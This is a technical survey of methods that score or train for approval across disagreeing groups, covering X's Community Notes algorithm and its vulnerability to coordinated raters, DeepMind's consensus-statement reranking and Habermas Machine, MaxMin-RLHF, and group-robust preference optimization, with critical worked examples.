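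This protection weakens for raters closer to the middle. If all of them are at +0.2 and rate the note helpful, the same calculation gives an intercept of 0.49, because their slight lean explains little of their approval. New raters also start near zero. As Goyal and colleagues explain, the penalty makes the model treat someone with few ratings as neutral, even though they may not be.

When only a few people from the other side have rated the note, each of their ratings can move the intercept much more than a rating from the majority. If nine raters at +1 and one at −1 all rate the note helpful, changing the lone rater's verdict to "not helpful" lowers the intercept by 0.34, while changing the verdict of one of the nine lowers it by only 0.04. A cross-group score has to give the lone rater some extra weight, but this means that one person acting carelessly or in bad faith can decide the result.

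Lower approval can also raise the line's height at zero when the line has to extend beyond the raters who produced it. Suppose that half of the raters sit at +0.5 and half at +1. Without penalties, the height at zero is twice the first group's approval rate minus the second's. If both groups approve at 0.8, the height is 0.8. If approval in the outer group falls to 0.6, the line slopes downward and its height at zero rises to 1.0. Selvam and colleagues prove that the penalized model has the same flaw, so in rare cases a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score. The minimum and the product of group approval rates never rise when a group's approval falls.

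### The rules around the score

X has added rules that address some of these problems. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note that appeals strongly to one side stays hidden even if its intercept is high. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from people with positive factors and four from people with negative ones, and sometimes more. This second rule would block the note that only raters at +0.2 had seen.

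Other rules concern accuracy. Raters can give a reason for their rating, and if many choose the same complaint, such as unreliable sources, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50. X's ranking guide, in the version from Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), also describes a check for notes that surprisingly many people call incorrect, given how unlikely those people were to say so. Such a note faces a higher threshold, and X may block it. The 2025 update itself added a rule that labels a note not helpful if raters on both sides mostly reject it. The rule averages the share of favourable ratings among people with positive factors and the share among people with negative factors. Although the model has no groups, several of the rules around it divide raters into two groups by whether their factor is positive or negative.

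X also tries to keep a note's status from changing back and forth. A note that has reached 0.40 may have to fall below 0.39 before it loses its status, and after two weeks X locks the result. The production code also changes the penalty by scaling it to the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset. With the 2022 weights, a note with that average number of ratings, half from each side, keeps 87% of its unpenalized intercept, while one with a tenth as many keeps 40%. Even if all of the second note's raters found it helpful, it would score only about 0.26. A note can therefore fail because too few people have rated it, and its low score is weak evidence of what a larger number would think.

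### The 2022 evidence

Twitter's researchers had 45 weeks of pilot data, with 15,368 notes and 7,544 raters. The median note had four ratings, so they fitted the model only to notes with at least five ratings and raters who had given at least ten. They tested the selected notes on Twitter users who were not in the programme. One random group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, another saw the tweet with its note, and a third saw both and said whether the note was helpful.

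The first of the two main surveys, in December 2021, had 7,387 respondents and 38 notes. It compared the model with a simpler rule that selected a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw notes chosen by the simpler rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely. The model's notes also scored about 3 percentage points higher on perceived helpfulness among Democrats and about 10 points higher among Republicans.

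This is the only part of the study that shows what the model adds to a simple vote, and it probably overstates the model's advantage somewhat. The researchers used the same survey to choose among several families of algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to look better than it is. The second survey, in April 2022, tested the chosen algorithm on 46 newer notes with 15,935 respondents. The reduction in agreement was about 26%, compared with 41% in the first survey. Luck in the first survey may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also included notes in the second that would have fallen short of the display threshold.

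In April, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. These rates are better evidence of cross-group approval than the intercept, because they measure each group's approval directly and come from people who had no part in scoring the notes. Such a large gap between the parties is possible when one side's enthusiasm can offset the other's doubts in the score, though the survey doesn't show whether the formula caused it. The notes reduced agreement with the tweets about as much among Republicans as among Democrats, as far as the researchers could detect.

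Wojcik and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live platform and found that people who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet those posts than a control group that saw no notes. This is evidence for showing notes, but the experiment didn't test whether notes chosen by average approval would have done as well.

### One dimension of disagreement

The 2022 team gave each rater a single viewpoint number because the dataset was small. Adding a second number reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. The team expected to add more as the programme grew, but by January 2025 X had 126.9 million ratings and the production model still used a single viewpoint number per rater.

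Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, defend using a single dimension. They argue that a model with more dimensions might start to bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note, and give credit for agreement unrelated to ideology. Goyal and colleagues add that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so extra dimensions may mostly capture noise. They also point out that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

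That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because members of Congress vote under party pressure and Community Notes covers many countries. Blair and colleagues object to using a single set of groups, and their objection also applies to a single scale, because a note about a war can get credit for bridging a divide over taxes. X partly addresses this by fitting separate versions of the model for certain topics and for regions where the programme is new. Each version learns from its own ratings, so a rater can have one position on the general scale and another within a topic.

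### Notes that nobody sees

Only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes in the January 2025 data had the status "helpful", although raters had marked notes helpful in 59.7% of all ratings. Another 4.0% were "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. X was right to hide some of these notes, so the figures don't measure how many good ones it missed.

Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many helpful notes the algorithm misses. They simulated ratings from raters with known viewpoints on notes of known helpfulness, then ran X's open-source code on the result. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that should have appeared. When each note received a realistic number of ratings, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. The exact percentages depend on how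 they designed the simulated raters. The contrast between full and sparse data is more convincing because they generated both sets of ratings from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes, so most of the loss seems to come from missing ratings.

Delay adds to the problem. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours before a successful note appears, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that in November 2025, after criticism that the system was too slow, X began piloting a new way of combining ratings.

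Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, tracked the eventual scores of notes. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note gets after many ratings, because there is no outside measure of a note's quality, so raters who share the crowd's mistakes would also gain influence.

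### Coordinated raters

The model infers a rater's viewpoint from behaviour, so people who act as if they disagree can pass for different sides. Selvam and colleagues tested how far a coordinated group could exploit this, using real ratings in an offline copy of the system. They estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift over the threshold up to 10.7% of notes that were less than two weeks old and had scores in the bottom half. Fake votes for only one side would achieve much less, since the model would attribute them to viewpoint. A high intercept is therefore evidence of agreement between people who differ only if their apparent differences are real.

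The estimate covers the core model without X's other defences, which include software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar voting patterns. It also leaves out the ordinary raters who would arrive once a note became visible and might vote it down again. As a result of the research, X added another check, which recalculates the score using only ratings that X solicited and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much.

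Suppressing a good note takes less sophistication. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, no deserving note got through when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, even without coordinating, because the filter for unreliable raters could no longer distinguish these raters from honest ones. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a real attempt, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on one of its owner's posts. The note had gained helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the subscribers' votes made the difference. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another.

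X still relies on measured ratings to decide which notes to show, and a newly written text has none. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a note's intercept and factor from its wording, with moderate accuracy. The network's input included neither the post that the note was about nor the pages that the note linked to, so it could learn what kinds of wording raters on both sides tend to accept but could not check whether a note was true.

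## DeepMind's consensus statements: predicting each person's rating and reranking

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describe a system that scores new text before anyone has rated it. They asked small groups of people for their opinions on a political question and had a language model draft statements that the whole group might endorse. The system predicts each member's approval of each draft, combines the predictions into one score per draft and keeps the draft with the highest score. Later proposals for cross-group approval use the same steps.

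### From several opinions to one statement

The questions concerned British politics, such as whether to lower speed limits or renationalise the railways. A language model generated 3,500 questions from 152 handwritten examples. The researchers then removed unsuitable ones by hand, including any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. The remaining 2,922 probably left out some of the most bitter disputes. Across the whole study, 3,211 people from the UK took part in 746 groups of four or five.

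Each member had five minutes to write a short opinion. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, drafted 16 statements from the question and the opinions. A reward model, also built from Chinchilla, then took the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and predicted, as a number, how much that member would agree with the draft. With five members and 16 drafts, it made 80 predictions. A formula called a welfare function combined the five predictions for each draft into one score, and the group saw the draft with the highest score. Members rated it from 1 to 7 for agreement and, separately, for quality.

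The reward model takes the person's opinion as input, so it can give the same draft a high score for one member and a low score for another, which a pooled reward model cannot do.

To train the reward model, the researchers had participants rate many statements, each of them twice. They discarded the ratings of about a third of the participants for inconsistency. From the remaining ratings they made 10,434 training pairs, each consisting of two statements that one person had rated more than a point apart. On new questions, the model was better than six simple rules at picking the statement a person preferred. These rules included choosing the longer statement and choosing the one with the most words in common with the person's opinion. A second round of data collection improved the model's accuracy by only about 1%.

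The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage because they wanted drafts that took a variety of positions. Predicted approval therefore affected the output mainly through reranking, although some fine-tuning examples came from a round in which an early reward model had chosen which drafts participants saw. Reranking also let the researchers change the welfare function without retraining.

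### The welfare function

If uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i and the group has n members, the score of a draft is

W = ( (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

where α is zero or more and sets how much the score favours the least satisfied members. This is the p-mean from the section on Polis and Remesh, with p = 1 − α and every person counted as a separate group of equal size. The score is the average at α = 0 and the n-th root of the product at α = 1, and it approaches the minimum as α grows.

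The minimum is risky because, as with any reward model trained on pairs, only the differences between one person's scores are meaningful. If the model gives draft X a score of 2 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and draft Y a score of 1 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, the minimum selects Y. If the model added 3 to both of Ben's scores, it would still make the same predictions about which draft he prefers, but the minimum would select X. The average selects X either way. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they assume scores are comparable between people "for simplicity". The average relies less on this assumption than the minimum does, though it still gives more weight to a person whose scores are further apart.

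### What the groups thought of the statements

In the main tests, the system reranked statements by their average predicted rating. The researchers judged it by participants' ratings rather than its own predictions, which matters because the best of 16 predicted scores tends to be an overestimate. They counted a win when one system's statements had higher average agreement in a group than another's, leaving out ties.

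In a test with 224 participants, the full system won 80% of comparisons with the original Chinchilla prompted with examples, and 82% with Chinchilla prompted without them. Much of that advantage came from fine-tuning. The full system beat the same fine-tuned model without reranking by a smaller margin. Bakker and colleagues compare the size of this gain to that of their 70-billion-parameter system over a 1.4-billion-parameter version, which it beat in 59% of comparisons. In their regression, reranking raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on familiar topics and 30% on new ones, while fine-tuning raised them by about 49% and 42%.

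Reranking seems to matter more on the questions that divided a group. Before writing anything, members rated a proposition such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and on about half of the questions they did not all take the same side. The table covers only those questions.

| System | Statements that divided the group less than the proposition | Questions on which a statement won everyone's agreement |
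|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with reranking | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without reranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did not increase unanimity, but reranking raised it by about nine percentage points. The confidence intervals for the two fine-tuned versions overlap slightly, so the true gain could be much smaller. Still, this is the study's most direct evidence that choosing statements by predicted approval can gain the approval of people who start on opposite sides.

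In one example from the paper, a statement did well without winning everyone's agreement. Three members of a group opposed a ban on smoking in the home, and one supported it. The full system wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but that the home is a private space. The three opponents agreed to varying degrees, rating the statement 5, 7 and 7, and the supporter somewhat disagreed, rating it 3. The fine-tuned model without reranking suggested a ban only where children are present. This sounds more like a compromise, but the same members rated it 4, 6, 4 and 2. All four, including the ban's supporter, gave a higher rating to the statement that sided with the majority.

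The researchers also compared the system with people by having participants rate three of its statements alongside the opinions that the other members of their group had written. Participants gave the statements a higher average rating than the opinions 78% of the time, and they preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time. This comparison favours the system, because the group members had been asked for their own views and had not tried to write something the others would accept.

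A model could also win by writing sensible, pleasant text that appeals to people whatever their opinions. To test for this, the researchers secretly left out one or two members' opinions in some five-person groups. Excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than included members did (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated quality about the same. So the statements depended on what particular people had written, although the test can't separate the drafting model's contribution from the reward model's.

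That dependence can be crude. In a randomly chosen example about subsidising house prices, the winning statement is one new sentence followed by one participant's whole opinion, copied word for word. It includes nothing of another participant's objection to any subsidy.

### No difference between the average, the product and the minimum

Bakker and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the system reranked statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted ratings. Each method was expected to choose the statements that scored highest on its own measure when people rated them, so choosing by the minimum should have given the highest minimum agreement. None of the three had the expected advantage. Statements chosen by the average actually had a higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum, and this was the only statistically significant difference.

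The researchers suggest that reranking by the average already helps the least satisfied member, so the three rules tend to favour the same drafts. The smoking example fits this explanation. The problem with Ben's scores could also have contributed, because a shift in his scores can change which draft the minimum selects without changing which draft the average selects. Prediction error may also have contributed, since the minimum depends on one person's score, whereas averaging over five people cancels some of the error. Many of the groups probably also had little disagreement for any rule to resolve.

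The experiment therefore supports reranking by predicted approval, but it gives no evidence that giving dissenters' predicted approval more weight works better than a plain average. A fairer test would use more divisive questions and ratings that are comparable between people.

### Individuals instead of groups, and statements instead of answers

This design has no rater groups and treats each person separately, so the average still favours the larger camp. The system also knows each person's opinion on the question. To score an answer for a chatbot's users in general, a developer would have to predict the approval of people who have written nothing about the question, perhaps from their party or their past ratings. The reward model's success with a newly written paragraph of opinion is weak evidence of how well it would do with such limited information.

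The output is also a joint position, often beginning with "We believe", and members rated how much they agreed with it. Someone who asks a chatbot about speed limits may instead want to know how lower limits affect accident rates. An answer to that question could be useful and fair without taking a position, and agreement is a poor guide to whether it is true. Bakker and colleagues warn that they did not train the system for factual accuracy.

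### The Habermas Machine

The system's successor, the Habermas Machine, replaced the welfare function with a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and combined the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares drafts head to head. A draft that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins, and near-identical drafts can't split the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that a welfare function has to compare how strongly people hold their preferences, which may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings also solve the problem with Ben, since adding 3 to all his scores leaves his ranking unchanged. But the vote moves the system further from cross-group approval, because a draft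 that three of five members rank first will win however much the other two dislike it.

Dissenters gained influence through a new step, in which group members criticised the winning statement and the machine revised it. The 2024 study estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants preferred the machine's first statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with brief training and a promised bonus, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

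Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the Habermas Machine applies its fair procedure only after a model has written the drafts, so people can choose only from those drafts. They instead built statements piece by piece, favouring wording that suited the least satisfied member. On three questions from the machine's data, their best method averaged 2.87 on a measure of how poorly a statement fits that member's opinion, against 15.69 for the machine itself. No people rated these statements, and the gap probably overstates any real improvement, because a language model calculated the measure, the new method searched for text that scored well on it, and the original statements came from a different model.

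*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's philosophical objection that Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The 2024 paper partly anticipated this by noting that a group statement can set out several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. But it tested groups of at most five people, and Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that pursuing endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. Low, Duys and colleagues found a similar tension in *Habermolt* (2026), which compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement for AI agents that represent absent users. No method was best both at reflecting the agents' positions and at giving a policymaker something to act on, though language models did the judging and the test covered only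 ten discussions.

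## MaxMin-RLHF: training on the least satisfied group of raters

DeepMind's system used predicted approval mainly to choose among a language model's drafts, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used predicted scores to train the model itself. The method sorts raters into groups by their past choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest. The tests used only synthetic groups, which differed in their style preferences, such as whether answers should be short or detailed.

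### The case against a single reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result, which quantifies how far a pooled reward model favours the larger group. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.9, and 20% come from a minority that prefers answer 1 with probability 0.2. The pooled model learns the weighted average, 0.76 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is 0.14 from the majority's probability and 0.56 from the minority's.

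With two groups, the error for one group is always the difference between the groups (here 0.7) times the other group's share. The theorem extends this to several groups and follows the error through to the trained language model. It defines a group's alignment gap as the reward the group would get from a model tuned for that group alone, minus the reward it gets from the model trained on pooled preferences. Both rewards are net of the drift penalty. The theorem sets a lower limit:

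alignment gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much further its preferences are from a reference group's than those of any other group, and C combines constants such as the strength of the drift penalty. A group therefore loses more if it is small or has unusual preferences.

The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that data are unlimited, and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. It also assumes that the language model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability, and that one group is clearly the most distant. The last step appears to contain a mistake, because it uses the square of the distance between two reward models but leaves ε · (1 − η) unsquared. That product is below 1, so the printed limit is too high. Correcting this would weaken the limit but not remove the gap.

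"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares one shared model with a separate model for each group. If two groups want opposite answers, no shared model can match both separate models. Training on the least satisfied group changes which group bears the loss. The argument for doing so is ethical, and Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory that a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off member.

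### How the method sorts raters

The developer must know which rater made each choice, but nothing else about the raters, and must choose the number of groups in advance. An expectation-maximization algorithm then starts with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps.

In the assignment step, the algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices. To score a model, it multiplies together the probabilities the model gave to each choice the rater made. Suppose a rater made three choices, to which model A gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and model B gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the algorithm assigns the rater to model A. In the fitting step, it refits each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it. The two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

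MaxMin-RLHF can group raters who never saw the same prompts, because a reward model takes the text of an answer as input. The clustering in Polis needs people to have voted on the same comments. However, MaxMin-RLHF assigns each rater entirely to one group, even when two reward models predict the rater's choices almost equally well.

### Training on the lowest group

The language model's objective is

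maximize: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where r_u is group u's reward model and E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that the language model writes. In each round, the algorithm estimates this average for every group and finds the lowest. It then updates the language model to raise that group's reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another group may be the lowest in the next round.

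The comparison between groups is the weakest part of the method. The groups' scores have no common zero, the same problem as with Ben's scores in the section on DeepMind. An arbitrary shift in one group's scores could therefore decide which group the model is trained to satisfy for the whole run, and the published algorithm doesn't put the scores on a common scale.

A developer could subtract each group's average score for the starting model's answers from that group's later scores, but training would then prioritize the group whose score had improved least, which may not be the least satisfied one. Identifying the least satisfied group requires ratings with a fixed meaning, such as whether a rater approves of an answer.

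### The minimum of averages and the minimum on each answer

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over everything the model writes and then takes the lowest group average. A developer could instead take the lowest group reward for each answer and then average those rewards. The two methods can favour different behaviour, even when the model has only two possible answers to a question.

| Answer | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Minimum |
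|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the developer takes the minimum on each answer, the model should always give T, and group A's average approval is then 0.2. Under the MaxMin-RLHF objective, leaving aside the drift penalty, the model should mix S and T. If it gives S three times out of seven and T four times, average approval is 0.5 in both groups, so the minimum of the averages rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But whichever answer it gives, most of one group rejects it.

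If the model can also give a compromise answer that 45% of each group approves of, the minimum on each answer is higher for the compromise, but the minimum of averages is still higher for the mixture (0.5 against 0.45). The same thing can happen without randomness if a model takes one side's position on guns and the other side's on abortion.

A model can therefore earn a high MaxMin-RLHF reward even if individual answers lack cross-group approval. The objective makes sense if people ask many questions and will accept an answer they dislike to one question in exchange for an answer they like to another. That seems a poor assumption for political questions, where a user may see only one slanted answer. Taking the minimum across groups for each answer is better suited to cross-group approval, and it also gives each answer the score required for reranking.

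### Experiments with simulated raters

In the smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on film reviews. 80% of the preference comparisons came from a synthetic group that liked positive reviews and 20% from one that liked short reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label the majority's preferences and review length to label the minority's. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both, and each group was largely indifferent to what the other wanted.

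The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and preferences that clashed more directly. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following a written instruction for each group. In the first pair of groups, one wanted answers that a schoolchild could understand and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly, funny answers and unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 raters, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

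The researchers first fitted a single reward model to the schoolchild and PhD groups in different proportions. With equal numbers, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the schoolchild group was twice as large, accuracy was 73% for that group and 49% for the PhD group. At ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model was worse than chance at predicting the PhD group's choices. This is the paper's clearest evidence that pooling raters can fail a small group. The effect is probably stronger here than it would be among people, because GPT-4 had opposite instructions for the two groups.

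The clustering algorithm placed every simulated rater in the right group by its fourth iteration. But each of these raters followed a single instruction, and real people are rarely so consistent.

Finally, the researchers trained Tulu2-7B and compared its answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. GPT-4 judged which answer better fit each group's preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

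| Simulated group | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, 1:1 data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild level (majority at 10:1) | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| PhD level (minority) | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Concise (majority) | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Very informative (minority) | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Friendly and funny (majority) | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

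Compared with a single reward model trained on ten-to-one data, MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minorities and no lower for the majorities. However, the paper describes the clustering only for raters split evenly between the two groups, so the one-to-one column is the fairer comparison. The ten-to-one column also reflects the lopsided data. Compared with the single reward model trained on one-to-one data, MaxMin-RLHF gained 2 to 8 points for the groups labelled minorities and 1 to 2 points for the others. With 50 prompts, one changed verdict moves a percentage by about two points, so most of these gains could be due to chance, although MaxMin-RLHF scored higher for all six groups.

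Running the whole method on ten-to-one data would have been a more informative test. Only five or six of the 60 training raters would then have belonged to the minority, and the algorithm would have had to identify them and fit a reward model to their choices alone.

The win rates for the friendly and unfriendly groups add up to about 113% for MaxMin-RLHF and 108% for the single reward model trained on even data. If GPT-4 had judged only how friendly the answers were, they would have added up to 100%, because every win for one group would have been a loss for the other. GPT-4 was probably also rewarding qualities that both groups wanted, such as clearer or more complete answers. Some of the apparent success at satisfying opposed groups may therefore come from a general improvement in the answers.

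### Group Robust Preference Optimization

MaxMin-RLHF has to infer the groups and fit a reward model to each. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the developer already knows the groups, and they do without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model straight from recorded choices. For each pair of answers, DPO calculates

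h = log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))
loss = −log σ(β · h)

where π is the probability that the new model gives to an answer and π₀ is the starting model's. The loss falls as training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all the pairs, whereas Ramesh and colleagues minimize the average loss of the group for which it is highest.

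They do this by giving each group a weight. Each time the algorithm draws a pair from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Pairs from groups with large weights change the model more. The algorithm also corrects for the amount of data, so a small group isn't at a disadvantage. Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12 after five pairs from each group. The weight shifts gradually towards the worse-served group, while MaxMin-RLHF gives each update entirely to the least satisfied group.

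Ramesh and colleagues also have a different aim. They add the group's identity to the prompt so the model can learn to answer a Nigerian user and a Japanese user differently. The worst-off group is then the one whose preferences the model has learned least well, rather than the one that most dislikes a shared answer. A model could therefore do well for every group without writing any answer that two groups both accept.

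Removing the group labels would force the model to give everyone the same answers, but that alone wouldn't produce a compromise. Suppose group A always chooses answer 1 and group B always chooses answer 2. The highest group loss is then smallest at h = 0, which leaves the relative probabilities of the two answers unchanged. DPO learns only from pairs already in the data, so it can't try a third answer. Reinforcement learning can, because the model writes new answers during training.

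Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on two synthetic groups and then on survey data from five countries. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. For each question, they treated the country's most popular option as the chosen answer and another randomly picked option as the rejected one. The model was Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

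On average over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and smaller differences between countries. Both versions used a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. The two worst-served groups were behind before this stage of training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these groups are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so giving more weight to groups with little data would not have helped it.

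The survey responses are closer to real disagreement than GPT-4 playing a rater who likes unfriendly answers, because they came from people. But treating the most popular option as a country's preference leaves out everyone there who chose something else, and picking a survey option is very different from judging a chatbot's answer. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and offer a setting that blends the two objectives.

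### Clusters that are too coarse or too small

Both methods treat a group as having one set of preferences. If the groups are few and large, averaging hides the disagreement within each one, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Small groups avoid this but supply little data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* raises both problems and notes that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about surveys, where an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer people than an estimate for gender alone.

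Taking the minimum makes small groups of raters a bigger problem, because the lowest estimate is often lowest only by chance. Suppose five groups all have a true approval rate of 60%, and a developer asks 25 people in each. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 49% on average. If the developer asks 2,500 people in each group, it will be about 59%. With small samples, training could therefore focus on a group that is no less satisfied than the others.

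*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* proposes an alternative that needs neither groups nor rater identities. It trains an ensemble of weighted reward models to match how raters' preferences are split. If 70% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, then reward models holding 70% of the weight should score answer 1 higher. The developer fits the first reward model to the recorded vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, adjusting the weights after each addition. The paper proves that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will tolerate.

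The researchers tested this on four datasets, three with human raters and one with model-generated scores. On all four, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model could achieve if its preferred answer were counted as getting 100% of the vote. For a 70–30 split, such a model's squared error is at least 0.09. This baseline is easy to beat, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can itself predict a 70% chance. It is more useful to know that the models in an ensemble ranked new answers differently, so the ensemble offers several distinct points of view.

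Those points of view do not necessarily belong to actual groups of people. The paper acknowledges that many different populations can produce the same vote shares. Suppose raters split 50–50 on a question about guns and again on one about abortion. The same half may have chosen the conservative answer both times, or each rater's two answers may be unrelated. The vote shares are identical in both cases, but bridging depends on whether the same people vote together across questions.

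Pairwise calibration addresses the objection to clusters by giving up information that cross-group approval needs. The paper suggests showing users several answers, matching an answer to a user's stated preference, sampling from the ensemble, or distilling the answers into one statement, but it doesn't take a minimum over the ensemble. For cross-group approval, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues may have a better solution to the problem with clusters. They keep each person's votes and average over many ways of dividing the voters.

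### Later work on group minimums and consensus

Several papers from 2026 develop the idea of protecting the worst-served group, but few seek a shared answer. *APPA* (2026) trains a language model with PPO on a combination of group rewards that adapts during training, and reports both the average and the lowest group score. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it averages each group's score over all test questions before taking the minimum. A model could therefore get a high minimum score by matching different groups' preferences on different questions.

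*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage, when a developer with a limited budget decides whose feedback to collect. Its formula lets the developer prioritize certain groups. The formula also has an exponent that controls how much the worst-off groups count, like the one in the p-mean. The paper proves that when this exponent is negative enough, the priorities stop mattering and the best plan is the one that does most for the worst-off group. This could help with the problem of small groups, because a developer can recruit more raters from a group whose preferences are poorly known.

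*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies welfare guarantees for several groups at once and allows a person to belong to more than one. But its model has access to each user's group memberships and can answer accordingly. As with Ramesh and colleagues' method, every group can do well even if no single answer is acceptable to all of them.

The word "consensus" can also mislead. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, describe a training method based on consensus, but the parties to it are objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, each with its own reward model. When a change would hurt one objective and help the others, the method reduces the weight of the objection by a factor of

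2σ(−S)

where S measures how much the others gain. (The formula also has a temperature setting, taken as 1 here.) If S is 0, the objection keeps its full weight, but if S is 2, it keeps only about 24%. The purpose is to let training pass through a temporary loss on the way to a better result for every objective. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 7.49 on helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by a language model, against 7.13 for the best alternative.

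That may be reasonable for balancing humour against helpfulness. But if the objectives were replaced with rater groups, the method would discount a minority's objection most heavily when the majority had the most to gain, which is nearly the opposite of training on the least satisfied group.

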